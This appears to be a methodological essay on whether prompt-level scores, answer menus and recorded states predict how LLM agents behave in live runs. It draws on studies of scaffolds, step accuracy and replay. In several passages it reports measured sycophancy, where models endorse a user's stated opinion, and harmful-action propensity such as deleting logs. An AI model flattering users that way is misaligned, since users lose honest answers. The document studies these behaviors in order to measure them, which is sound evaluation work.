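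A model choosing among actions can also favor different kinds of action than a model writing them. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that propose several shell commands each turn and a selector model that picks one. The selector chose more edits and tests, and fewer inspections, than a random pick from the same proposals. The selector was instructed to pick the action that made the most progress, which probably explains part of the difference. A scored menu with similar wording could lower the score for listing the files, even if the agent usually starts by doing that.

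### The same questions with and without options

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports the largest test of how answer options affect measured safety. The main study covers six models from February 2026: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Mistral Large 2, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. The models answered questions from four safety benchmarks, either in a direct call or inside one of three scaffolds, producing 60,112 scored evaluations. BBQ tests for social bias, and TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions. XSTest and OR-Bench, combined into one benchmark, test whether a model refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. The fourth benchmark consists of sycophancy questions, also from Perez and colleagues, that ask for the model's opinion after the user has revealed their own.

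In a separate experiment, five of the models (all but Gemini) answered 220 questions both with and without answer options. Some of the questions came from a test of knowledge about AI and from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark.

| Test | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (share not sycophantic) | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
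| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Removing the options raised the scores on all three safety tests and lowered the score on MMLU. The MMLU score may have fallen because recognizing a correct answer is easier than recalling it, but some of the open-ended questions were also incomplete without their options. Gringras suggests that the menu encourages sycophancy by displaying the flattering answer, which the model would otherwise have to produce itself. The experiment did not test this explanation.

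The format also changed which model looked best. GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic in multiple choice, at 57.1% compared with 42.1% for Opus 4.6. In open-ended answers, Opus scored 33 points higher and led with 75.0%, while GPT-5.2 scored only 3 points higher, at 60.0%.

A program graded the multiple-choice answers by extracting the chosen letter, while a language model judged the open-ended ones. A lenient judge could therefore produce the higher safety scores without any change in behavior. The fall on MMLU is evidence that the judge was not lenient about everything, but each test had its own grading instructions, so it could still have been lenient on the safety tests alone. Grading also had large effects elsewhere in the study. When Gringras replaced the judge with a program that detects refusals by keyword, four of five exploratory findings appeared, reversed or grew. *I Used Safety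 Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a February 2026 account of the same project, gives a BBQ difference of 16.2 points, more than three times the figure in the October revision. The sycophancy difference is the same in both, and is so large that only severe leniency could explain all of it.

### When a scaffold drops the menu

The main study began as a test of scaffolds, but the answer options turned out to explain part of its largest effect. The ReAct scaffold alternates reasoning with tool calls. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticizes the answer, and the first may then revise it. The map-reduce scaffold splits a question into sub-questions, sends each to a separate call of the model (a worker), and combines the results in a final call. Averaged over all benchmarks, 75.9% of answers were safe in direct calls, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the multi-agent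 scaffold and 68.6% with map-reduce. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold stayed within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance for calling them equivalent to a direct call. Map-reduce lowered measured safety by 7.3 points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1).

Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs and found option markers such as "(A)" in 75 of the original questions. The markers appeared in 0 of 150 prompts to the first worker, 3 of 148 to the second and 5 of 125 to the third. The workers therefore answered open-ended questions, and the final call, which included the options, had to turn their answers into a letter. To measure the effect, Gringras gave the options back to the workers on 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA.

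| Model | Direct call | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

The first three numeric columns show the number of safe answers out of 200. The missing options probably explain most of the loss of safe answers for three models, less than half for GPT-5.2 and none for Llama 4. The workers were also told to consider the options, which may explain some of the recovery. The February account's conclusion that "the scaffold finding was actually a format finding" is too strong for these numbers.

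Removing the answer options partway through a task also has a different effect from never providing them. On TruthfulQA, models scored 5.7 points higher without options, but map-reduce lowered their score by 19.3 points, from 83.5% to 64.2%. This is plausibly because the answer to a sub-question may match none of the original options, and the final call must still fit it to one of them. The same problem arises whenever someone converts an agent's free response into the nearest item on a menu.

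The averages also hide opposite effects on individual models. Under map-reduce, Opus 4.6's share of non-sycophantic answers fell from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4's rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. Averaged over the five models with usable sycophancy data, the change was 0.4 points. Gringras found a possible explanation in the sub-questions. When they mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions, 74.6% of the final answers were sycophantic, compared with 60.3% otherwise. Such mentions appeared in half of Opus's sets of sub-questions and a quarter of Llama 4's. This correlation comes from an exploratory analysis, so the mentions may not be the cause.

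Even scaffolds that kept the options intact changed results on some benchmarks. With the critic, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on BBQ questions whose passage contains the answer, as models more often replied that the passage didn't say. A follow-up kept the number of calls fixed and changed only the reviewing instructions. Neutral instructions moved each model's BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points, while instructions to search aggressively for bias lowered it by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral. The wording of the scaffold's prompts mattered more here than the number of steps.

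These scaffolds answered benchmark questions and changed nothing outside the conversation. ReAct had only a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search over the prompt, and about three quarters of its runs used none of these tools. The study is good evidence about how menus affect answers, but weaker evidence about agents that delete files. Gringras also built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, although map-reduce still lowered measured safety by 5.6 points with Opus excluded.

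### Recognizing an action and constructing one

An agent that has decided to archive the logs still has to write a working command, with the right directory and a destination with enough room. A menu removes this step. Che and colleagues' household agents show how much can depend on the menu, because their two settings differed only in the list of possible actions. All the agents came from the same 7-billion-parameter model. The researchers trained one to predict what it would observe next, another to predict observations from other situations, and a third with rewards decided by coin flips.

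| Agent | Success with list | Success without list |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.48% | 0.02% |
| Trained on true observations | 37.30% | 8.95% |
| Trained on mismatched observations | 34.55% | 14.52% |
| Trained with random rewards | 30.41% | 14.34% |

Of the three trained agents, the one trained on true observations performed best with the menu and worst without it. A developer who compared them using the menu would have picked the worst one for an environment without a menu. Without the menu, 98% of the untrained agent's steps executed no action because the command was malformed or impossible in the current state.

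Other models show the same dependence in games. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), removing the legal moves from the prompt lowered a trained model's average return at tic-tac-toe from 0.75 to 0.45. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) gave nearly all its models a list of legal moves because they could not play effectively without one. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) had models play 30 games per setting against an opponent that moved at random, where a score of 50 means as many wins as losses. When the models could look up the board and the legal moves, Grok 3 Mini scored 61.7 and o4-mini scored 73.3. Without access to the legal moves, Grok 3 Mini fell to 36.7 but o4-mini rose to 86.7, so not every model depends on such a list.

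For recent models, writing a valid command may no longer be the main difficulty. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared judging an action with carrying it out, using tasks such as refunding a duplicate charge. In the static version, the model was given all the relevant evidence and judged whether a proposed action was permitted. In the interactive version, the agent had to find the evidence, construct the action and submit it. It succeeded only if it established every required fact before acting, so a correct refund issued without checking the charge counted as a failure.

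On the same 100 cases, DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged the proposed action correctly in 95% and completed 52%. GLM-5.2 judged 97% correctly and completed 28% in one scaffold, and judged 99% correctly and completed 33% in another. All 100 proposed actions were valid, so a model that approved everything would have scored 100% on the static version. Lin and colleagues therefore added 24 actions with a wrong argument. The models rejected every one, so approving everything doesn't explain their high scores, though 24 examples is a small sample.

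They also ran a more careful control with 33 tasks, each in three variants. The correct answer was to allow the variant with a valid action, block the one with a wrong argument, and defer on the one missing a decisive piece of evidence. Always approving would now score 33.3%. This time the agent received the proposed action in the interactive version too, and only had to find the evidence and decide.

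The gaps for the three configurations above shrank from 43, 69 and 66 points to 11, −10 and 13. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code scored 100% on the static version and 94.9% on the interactive one, and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex scored 99.0% and 93.9%. Supplying the action may therefore remove much of the difficulty. But the control also scored only the decision, without requiring complete evidence first, so it can't isolate how much of the difficulty comes from constructing an action.

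Invalid outputs complicate even these smaller gaps, because a response that breaks the required format counts as a wrong decision. In one scaffold, GLM-5.2 got 73 of 99 correct on the static version and 83 of 99 on the interactive one. But 23 of its static responses were invalid, compared with only one of its interactive responses. Among valid responses, the gap reverses, with 96% correct on the static version and 85% on the interactive one. In the same scaffold, Opus 5 had 5 invalid static responses and 24 invalid interactive ones, and its 22-point gap shrinks to 4 points among valid responses. Excluding invalid responses isn't clearly right either, since they may be more common on hard cases, and an agent whose output the software can't read has still failed. But formatting can account for most of a gap, or hide one, so a study of menus should report invalid responses separately.

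Most failures in the full interactive tasks happened before the point where a menu would appear. In single-action runs where the agent acted, it did so before completing the required investigation 37% to 67% of the time, depending on the configuration. When it acted after completing the investigation, it succeeded at least 93% of the time in nine of the ten configurations. A menu with all the evidence attached therefore tests the part that agents already do well. Such a menu also fails to separate good agents from bad ones. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, each in its usual scaffold, scored 97.7% and 96.5% on the benchmark's own static judgments, but they succeeded on single-action tasks 32.1% and 61.1% of the time.

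Having a model write out its action as well as choose a category recovers part of what a menu omits. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, had models decide whether to act, ask a question or propose relaxing a constraint, and then write out the action, question or proposal. GPT-6 Astra chose the right category in 92.6% of 4,320 tasks, but its whole response passed the checks in only 50.8%. It chose the right category in all 720 cases that called for relaxing a constraint, but none of those responses passed. Much of this was due to the test, whose instructions did not always specify the form the checker required.

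Li and colleagues built pairs of similar tasks in which only one task called for a question or a relaxed constraint. Astra got both decisions right in 76.7% of these pairs under the original instructions, and in 98.3% when the instructions spelled out what it had to write after choosing. A model's choice from a menu can therefore depend on what it has to write next, which a prompt that asks only for a letter leaves out.

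### When a menu is the right test

Some agents do choose from menus. *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Game Agents* (2024) distinguishes games that offer a set of choices from games in which the player must type a valid command. In the first kind, selecting an option is the whole action. *Think Once, Act Fast* (2026) describes a scaffold that turns every step into such a choice by giving the model the goal, the current observation and the recent history, followed by a labeled list of legal actions, sometimes with the predicted effect of each. For that agent, a scored prompt in the same layout reproduces the live step, and the menu's coverage is 100%. The same is true of a model that approves or blocks commands proposed by other agents. Lin and colleagues' static test is close to that job, if the reviewing model also receives complete evidence.

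This defense holds only if the agent would see the same menu at that step. Cutting 30 legal chess moves to four omits actions again, and adding a list of legal moves to a game that doesn't provide one makes the game easier. A command line has no complete list of actions, so the researcher always has to choose which ones to include in a menu for the disk-space agent.

The other argument for menus is that they make models comparable. Every model faces the same alternatives, and a program can score the answers without a judge whose leniency might vary. This is an advantage, given how much Gringras's results depended on the scoring. But the comparison covers only what models choose from that list. Removing the list changed how GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 ranked on sycophancy, and how Che and colleagues' trained agents ranked. Menus are therefore a reasonable way to compare whether models can tell a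 bad action from a good one, but a risky way to predict which of them will behave better without a list.

For agents that write their own commands, the menu should come from what they write. A researcher can sample 50 free responses to the disk-space prompt from each model, group them by action and build one menu from all the groups. The researcher should report the share of each model's responses that the menu covers alongside its scores. If a later sample of 50 contains nothing outside the menu, the missing actions probably make up less than about 6% of that model's choices. Sampling captures common behavior well enough, but it will usually miss an action that the agent takes once in a thousand runs, so the researcher has to add that action by hand. The added action's score then measures how readily the model would choose it when it is suggested.

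## Whether the test uses situations the agent would reach

Suppose the disk-space agent usually starts by emptying a cache, and in 90% of runs this frees enough space for it to stop. In the other 10%, the disk is still nearly full and the agent deletes the logs with probability 58%. A scored prompt that describes the nearly full disk gives deletion 58%. That is correct for the situation, but the agent deletes the logs in only 5.8% of its runs. For an action that an agent takes at most once per run, the rate is a sum over situations:

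rate(a) = Σₛ reach(s) × score(a | s)

Here reach(s) is the share of runs in which the agent gets to situation s, where s includes the history that led there. A scored prompt gives a single score, which doesn't measure reach(s). This may explain part of Jaipersaud and Creager's result, since their agent had to find the dilemma in the mailbox before it could act on it.

A recorded state is more realistic than an invented situation because some agent or person reached it. But the tested agent might have acted differently several steps earlier and never reached that state.

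### How an agent's actions change what it faces

Two agents that differ at one step can face different situations from then on. Researchers in imitation learning, who train programs to copy an expert's recorded actions, dealt with this problem long before language-model agents existed. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), Ross and Bagnell considered a program whose probability of error averages ε over the situations the expert reaches, and which can incur a penalty of up to 1 at each of T steps.

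If the copy always faced the expert's situations, its errors would add about Tε to the total penalty, where T is the number of steps and ε is the error rate. But an error can put it in a situation that the expert's recordings don't cover. In the worst case, it then receives the full penalty at every remaining step. Ross and Bagnell proved that the added penalty is at most T²ε, and in some tasks it does grow with the square of T. With 50 steps and an error rate of 1%, Tε is 0.5 and T²ε is 25. Many agents can recover from a mistake, so the actual increase may be below this upper limit.

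In 2011, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger. The copy acts, the expert says what it would have done in each situation the copy reached, and the copy trains on those answers as well. If the expert can recover from a single mistake with little added loss, the copy's extra loss grows only in proportion to T. The same remedy works for testing, where it means measuring an agent's choices in situations it reached by itself.

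### What step accuracy can guarantee

Step accuracy on recorded states does guarantee some level of task success under certain assumptions. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, derived the guarantee for agents that operate phones and websites through screenshots. It depends on four quantities:

- H is the maximum number of steps in a run.
- M is step accuracy, the agent's average probability of taking the reference action (the one in the recording) in a recorded state.
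- η is the average probability that the agent takes some other valid action, for which step accuracy gives no credit.
- C is the mismatch between the states the agent reaches and the recorded ones. For each state, divide its share of the steps in the agent's runs by its share of the recorded steps. C is the largest of these ratios, so a C of 1.5 means that no state is more than 1.5 times as common in the agent's runs as in the recordings.

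In a recorded state, the agent takes the reference action with probability M, another valid action with probability η, and an invalid action with probability 1 − M − η. States where the agent tends to go wrong may be more common in its own runs than in the recordings, but at most C times as common. The average probability of an invalid action per step in its own runs is therefore at most C × (1 − M − η).

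If every failed run contains at least one invalid action, the probability of failure can't exceed the sum of these probabilities over all H steps. Subtracting that sum from 1 gives the guarantee:

success ≥ 1 − H × C × (1 − M − η)

Suppose that H is 10, C is 1.5 and step accuracy is 80%. If the agent takes other valid actions 19% of the time, 1% of its actions are invalid, and the guaranteed success rate is 1 − 10 × 1.5 × 0.01, or 85%. If it takes other valid actions 15% of the time, 5% of its actions are invalid, and the guaranteed rate falls to 25%. Step accuracy is the same in both cases, so the drop is due entirely to the difference of four percentage points in η.

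The recordings don't reveal η because they contain only one action per state, so someone has to judge whether each alternative would also have worked. Yang and colleagues give an example with a single decision, which can be applied to the disk-space task. The reference action could be compressing the logs, with archiving them also valid and deleting them invalid. One agent compresses 20% of the time, archives 70% and deletes 10%. Another compresses 40%, archives 10% and deletes 50%. The second agent's step accuracy is twice as high, but it succeeds 50% of the time, compared with 90% for the first.

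### When the guarantee is empty

The formula gives zero or less once the share of invalid actions reaches 1/(H × C). With a C of 1.5, this happens at 6.7% for 10 steps and 1.3% for 50 steps. At 10 steps and 10% invalid actions, the formula gives −50%, which is uninformative and doesn't predict failure, since the agent might correct its mistakes.

The value of C in this example is also optimistic. Yang and colleagues define C more strictly, comparing each step of the agent's runs separately with all the recorded steps together. They also treat the history as part of the state, so a state from step 3 can't occur again at step 7. At least one of the H steps must make up no more than 1/H of the recordings, so C is at least H. In a 10-step task, C would be at least 10, and there would be a guarantee only if fewer than 1% of the agent's actions were invalid. Their proof also works with the averaged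 version of C used above, which makes a value of 1.5 possible.

Three assumptions are necessary for the guarantee, and each can easily fail:

- Every state the agent reaches must occur in the recordings. If the history counts as part of the state, one differently worded command is enough to break this, and C no longer has a finite value.
- Every failed run must contain an invalid action. An agent that keeps inspecting files may do nothing wrong at any step and still run out of time.
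- The reference action must always be valid. Yang and colleagues put the error rate in AndroidControl, a widely used collection of recorded phone tasks, at roughly 20% for action types and screen positions, and they filtered out mismatched examples before using it.

A real guarantee is therefore hard to calculate from recordings, and measuring C requires the live runs that the recordings were supposed to replace. The formula is more useful for showing why step accuracy can mislead. Step accuracy can rise because the agent makes fewer mistakes or switches from one valid action to another, but only the first improves task success.

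The same argument gives an upper limit for propensity. If an agent takes a harmful action with average probability p in recorded states, at most H × C × p of its runs include a harmful action. This limit has no η because someone labels the harmful actions directly instead of comparing each action with a reference. With 50 steps, a C of 1.5 and a p of 0.1%, the limit is 7.5%. But if the agent can reach a kind of situation that the recordings lack, the argument gives no limit, and safety tests are often meant to cover unusual situations.

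### What happens when another model takes over

In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) measured how quickly recorded states stop applying to a different model in systems that switch between cheap and expensive models within a run. Developers often test such systems by replay. They take a stored run, substitute another model's recorded output at some step, and assume the rest of the run would have stayed the same. Testing a model on every state of another agent's trajectory relies on a similar assumption.

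Gonuguntla tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from software projects, using a simple scaffold that lets the model run shell commands for up to 50 steps. The two models were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, both quantized, meaning their weights are stored at lower numerical precision to save memory. Each experiment started with a complete run by one model. Gonuguntla then replayed the first 30% or 70% of that run's commands in a fresh copy of the environment, and the other model continued from there with the recorded history in its prompt.

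The rebuilt environments matched the originals almost perfectly. Of 11,702 commands executed again, only one returned a different status code. Each fork also had a control in which the original model continued from the same point, so that randomness in how the models ran would not be mistaken for an effect of the switch. The study took about 900 runs.

The table shows how the continuations differed from the original run. Edit distance is 0 if the commands are identical and 1 if they are completely different. A recorded state counts as valid until the first command that differs.

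| Switch | Fork point | Edit distance, same model | Edit distance, other model | Valid states, same model | Valid states, other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small to large | 30% | 0.67 | 0.94 | 27.3% | 3.2% |
| Small to large | 70% | 0.49 | 0.75 | 62.7% | 34.4% |
| Large to small | 30% | 0.23 | 0.90 | 73.8% | 8.0% |
| Large to small | 70% | 0.16 | 0.61 | 85.8% | 39.4% |

After an early switch, the new model's first command differed in 74% to 77% of forks, and only 3% to 8% of the remaining recorded states were still valid. Later switches had less effect, probably because the new model took over work that was mostly finished. The effect of the switch was larger than the noise in all four comparisons.

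Both models ran at temperature zero, which should make them repeat themselves exactly. But in the controls, where each model continued its own run, the small model departed from the recording in 90% to 96% of forks and the large one in 50% to 53%. Gonuguntla attributes this to the small model's numerical format and to the processing of several requests at once. The switches from the large model to the small one are therefore the clearest evidence, since the large model repeated itself more often. At early forks in the large model's runs, the first command differed from the recording in 5.6% of forks when the large model continued and in 76.7% when the small model took over.

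These percentages probably overstate how much the situations changed. Gonuguntla compared commands as exact text, so two ways of listing the same directory count as different, and every later state then counts as invalid, even though the files might be identical and the next decision much the same. A small difference in the history may or may not change a prompt's score, and edit distance can't show whether it does.

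The study also looked at whether the bugs got fixed. Switching models changed the outcome in five forks across three tasks, and four of these were early and late switches on the same two tasks. None of the 359 control forks changed the outcome. Gonuguntla predicted the result of each switch from the new model's own stored run on the same task. These predictions were right 97% to 100% of the time, but only because nearly every run failed. They missed all three successful switches to the large model and included two successes that never happened, so predicting failure every time would have been more accurate.

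Five such cases are too few to support firm conclusions about outcomes. The original runs solved only 0% to 3% of tasks, and the study covered two small models from one family in one scaffold. Stronger models might agree more often on the obvious next command. The experiment shows that a different model can leave a recorded path almost immediately, but not that tests on recorded states rank models wrongly.

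### Why reweighting the recordings fails over long runs

Statisticians have a standard correction for data that came from a different decision-maker, called importance weighting. Each recorded run counts more if the new agent would have been more likely to produce it, and less if it would have been less likely. The weight of a run is a product over its steps:

weight = ∏ₜ π_new(aₜ | hₜ) / π_old(aₜ | hₜ)

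The environment's probabilities cancel here, as they do in Fujikawa and colleagues' divergence. Suppose the old agent deletes the logs half the time and the new one would delete them 80% of the time. Each recorded deletion then counts as 1.6 runs, and each run without one as 0.4. This works well for a single decision.

Over many steps, the weights become extremely uneven. Suppose every step offers two actions, which the old agent takes equally often and the new agent takes 80% and 20% of the time. The average squared weight is 1.36 after one step and 1.36ᵀ after T steps. Dividing the number of recorded runs by this average gives roughly the number of equally weighted runs that would be as informative. For 1,000 recorded runs, that number is about 46 after 10 steps. After 50 steps, it is less than one, and the estimate depends almost entirely on the run with the largest weight.

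Gonuguntla points out a further problem with using importance weighting on language models. The method requires the old agent to have had some chance of taking every action the new one might take, but commands are free text, and most have almost no probability under another model. At temperature zero, the old agent puts all its probability on one command, so every other command has zero probability. The method also requires the old agent's probabilities, which many closed models don't provide.

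More elaborate estimators combine the weights with a learned model that predicts a run's outcome. This makes the estimate steadier, but prediction errors can bias it. Gonuguntla suggests checking such estimators against forked runs but does not test any. Importance weighting is most promising for short tasks and small changes, such as one added sentence in an agent's instructions, where the two agents' probabilities are similar at every step.

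### Step accuracy and live success on phones and websites

Phone and web agents offer the best evidence on how much the mismatch matters in practice, since researchers have often tested the same systems on recorded states and in live runs. Yang and colleagues measured step accuracy on 398 recorded steps from AndroidControl and task success on 115 tasks from AndroidWorld, in which agents use real apps on a simulated phone. Four of their systems had almost identical step accuracy:

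| System | Step accuracy | Live success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with UGround | 57.0% | 42.6% |
| GPT-4.1 with UGround | 57.5% | 37.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 56.5% | 32.2% |
| GUI-Libra-3B | 57.3% | 25.2% |

A one-point difference in step accuracy is well within the noise, but a 17-point gap in live success probably isn't. In both tests, the two GPT systems used a separate model, UGround, to find the right place on the screen, so this alone doesn't explain why systems with the same step accuracy differed so much in live success.

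Across the 17 systems with both scores, step accuracy accounts for about 70% of the variation in live success in a linear fit (R² ≈ 0.70). But much of this comes from the difference between weak and strong systems. Among the 11 systems with step accuracy above 50%, R² falls to about 0.17.

The web results are similar. Yang and colleagues report step accuracy on recorded web tasks and success rates on live websites for 13 systems. A straight-line fit between the two measures has an R² of about 0.54, or about 0.19 without the weakest system. GPT-4o with UGround had a step accuracy of 36.2% and succeeded on 24.3% of live tasks. Qwen2.5-VL-32B had a higher step accuracy, 44.9%, but succeeded on only 13.5%. The live figures are uncertain because each averages the success rates from two AI judges. For Qwen2.5-VL-32B, one judge counted 7.3% of tasks as successes and the other counted 19.7%.

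Step accuracy can also be misleading about whether a change to a model helps. When Yang and colleagues removed written reasoning from both the training and the use of their 3-billion-parameter model, step accuracy on recorded web tasks rose slightly, from 42.7% to 43.4%. On recorded phone tasks it fell from 55.8% to 48.7%, which was the right direction but greatly understated the harm. Live success on the phone fell by more than half, from 25.2% to 12.2%.

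Yang and colleagues also followed two models through training, testing each saved version on recorded and live phone tasks. The correlation between the two scores was 0.76 overall, 0.89 in runs with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, and 0.63 in runs without it. They explain the difference with their formula: a model that stays close to its starting point reaches similar states and uses similar valid actions, so C and η change little and step accuracy mostly reflects real mistakes.

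That explanation is plausible, but their mathematical limit on C is too loose to establish it. The limit adds H√(2ε)/ρ to the starting model's C, where ε measures how far the new model may move and ρ is the frequency of the rarest recorded state. With 10 steps, 40,000 equally common states and an ε of 0.001, it adds nearly 18,000. The correlations also come from successive versions of two models, which are easier to rank than unrelated systems.

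### Letting the agent keep its own history

Ordinary tests on recorded states give the agent both a situation and a history from someone else's run. At step 5, for example, the prompt contains the four earlier actions from the recording, even if the agent would have chosen or described them differently. A semi-online score keeps the recorded screens but replaces some of the history with what the agent wrote.

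*UI-S1* (Lu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such score. The agent sees the first recorded screen and writes its reasoning and an action. If the action matches the recording, the agent gets the next recorded screen, with its own reasoning and action in the history. The test stops at the first mismatch. An agent that matches the first three steps of a 10-step task and misses the fourth has made 30% progress. The final score is the average of the agent's mean progress and the share of tasks it completes without a mismatch.

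Lu and colleagues report that this semi-online score predicts live success on AndroidWorld with an R² of 0.934. Ordinary step accuracy was a weaker predictor, with an R² of 0.470 when measured on AndroidControl and 0.398 on GUI Odyssey, another collection of recorded phone tasks. For example, AgentCPM-GUI-8B and Lu and colleagues' own model, UI-S1-7B, had nearly the same step accuracy on AndroidControl (69.2% and 68.2%) but succeeded on 16.4% and 34.0% of live tasks. Their semi-online scores were 13.9 and 24.4, a wide gap in the same direction as their live success.

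The published figure of 0.934 is probably too optimistic for a new set of models. Lu and colleagues list both scores for 11 systems, and a straight line fitted to all of them gives an R² of about 0.57, so the published figure must depend on which systems or which version of the score they used. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, for example, fits the line poorly. It scored 14.0 and succeeded on 31.5% of live tasks, while a smaller model trained on recorded steps scored 14.4 and succeeded on 15.7%. Several of the systems are also versions of one 7-billion-parameter model, and Lu and colleagues trained two of them with a method that closely resembles the test.

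*Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a different semi-online score. If the agent's action matches the recording, the test adds the agent's own reasoning and action to the history. If not, it adds the recorded action and continues. The score is still an average over all recorded steps, so an agent that makes an early mismatch loses credit for that step but can still earn it on later ones. Across six models, this score had an R² of 0.62 with live success on AndroidWorld, compared with 0.48 for ordinary step accuracy.

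With so few models, the improvement depends on a single comparison. Qwen2.5-VL-3B succeeded on only 13% of live tasks and Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking on 52%, yet the first had a slightly higher ordinary step accuracy (56.7% and 54.5%). The semi-online score ranks them correctly, at 55.9% and 57.7%. But in their main results, Qu and colleagues report a semi-online score of 54.8% for Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, which puts the two models in the wrong order again and lowers R² to 0.54. Without Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the improvement disappears.

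| Systems compared | R², ordinary step accuracy | R², semi-online score |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, as published | 0.47 | 0.93 |
| Lu and colleagues, the nine systems with all three scores | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Qu and colleagues, as published | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Qu and colleagues, with the other value for one model | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Qu and colleagues, without the weakest model | 0.67 | 0.65 |

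The choice of systems is a more likely reason the two studies differ than Lu and colleagues' rule of stopping at the first mismatch. Lu and colleagues compared several versions of one model whose training differed in exactly the way their score measures, whereas Qu and colleagues compared six models from four families. Stopping at the first mismatch rewards agents that can follow a whole task, but when Qu and colleagues also measured progress through each task, the R² was 0.54, lower than that of their step score. The studies also used different recordings: Lu and colleagues used AndroidControl, and Qu and colleagues averaged over five collections, two of them from Chinese apps.

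Semi-online scores are probably somewhat better than ordinary step accuracy, based on the nine systems where the two can be compared directly. But they correct only the history. The screens still come from the recording, and an agent gets no credit for a valid action that differs from the recorded one. Stopping at the first mismatch makes this worse, because an agent that opens the right page through a different menu scores zero on every later step.

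Qu and colleagues' data also show how much a single score can depend on whose history is in the prompt. They sampled 512 responses in each of 3,438 recorded states, with the recorded history and with the semi-online one. For GUI-Owl-7B, average step accuracy on the full benchmarks differed by less than two points between the two kinds of history. But using the agent's own history changed the probability of the correct action by an average of 45 percentage points in the states where it rose and 39 points in those where it fell. For two other models, the changes were 15 to 23 points. These changes mostly cancel in an average over thousands of states, but they can't cancel when a researcher scores only one dilemma.

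### Taking the situations from the agent's own runs

For the disk-space agent, a researcher could run the agent 20 times, save the full history at each step, and score the prompts at every point where deleting the logs is possible. These prompts contain the agent's wording, its earlier actions and the results it received. The share of runs that reach each kind of situation estimates reach(s), so the researcher can combine the scores into a rate with the formula at the start of this section.

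The researcher still has to do the 20 runs, but this gets more information out of them, since the scores can also show actions too rare to turn up in 20 runs. The researcher can check some of the scores by rebuilding the environment and letting the agent continue, as Gonuguntla did.

However, if each model is tested on situations from its own runs, a comparison between models combines differences in which situations they reach with differences in what they do there. A model may rarely delete logs because it is careful, or because it solves the problem before reaching a point where it might delete them. Both differences matter for predicting live behavior. To find out which model chooses better in the same situation, the researcher needs a common set of situations, and the fairest set would include some from each model's runs.

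Twenty runs will also usually miss a situation that comes up once in a thousand runs. If an emergency is too rare to appear in any practical number of runs, someone has to write the situation by hand. The score on that prompt then estimates what the agent would do if the emergency occurred, and the researcher needs a separate estimate of how often it occurs.

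## Whether good single steps add up to good runs

Even with correct scores for every situation an agent reaches, a researcher has to combine them to predict how the whole run will go. The simplest way is to multiply them. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, regardless of what happened before, and a single mistake ruins the run, it completes a task of T steps with probability pᵀ. An agent with 95% accuracy per step would complete 36% of 20-step tasks, while one with 99% accuracy would complete 82%.

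Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this formula to give the number of steps H that an agent can complete with success rate s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. Raising its accuracy to 99.5% doubles that length to 138 steps, but detecting a difference of half a percentage point takes at least 2,400 scored situations per agent.

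Sinha and colleagues offer the formula pᵀ only as an illustration. They note that it assumes step accuracy is constant and independent of earlier steps, and that the agent never corrects a mistake, but real agents violate both assumptions. If the formula held, step accuracy would always rank agents correctly on tasks of the same length, because pᵀ rises whenever p does.

### Recovery can reverse the ranking

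Suppose that an agent goes off track with probability e at each step and, once off track, returns with probability r at each later step. Its probability of being on track after T steps is then:

on track = r/(e + r) + e/(e + r) × (1 − e − r)ᵀ

An agent that errs on 5% of steps but recovers half the time at each later step is on track after 20 steps about 91% of the time. An agent that errs on only 2% of steps but never recovers is on track 67% of the time. Ranking the two by step accuracy therefore puts them in the wrong order, and the gap widens in longer runs, to 91% versus 36% after 50 steps.

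A test on recorded states mostly estimates e. Recorded demonstrations usually show someone doing the task correctly, so they rarely contain a mistake the agent would have to repair.

Recovering from errors probably matters a lot for current agents because their runs are long. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that public models now succeed half the time on checkable tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. If such a task took 500 steps, an agent that never recovered from errors would need 99.86% accuracy per step to succeed half the time. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, METR attributes the growth in the length of tasks models can complete mainly to better reliability and error recovery.

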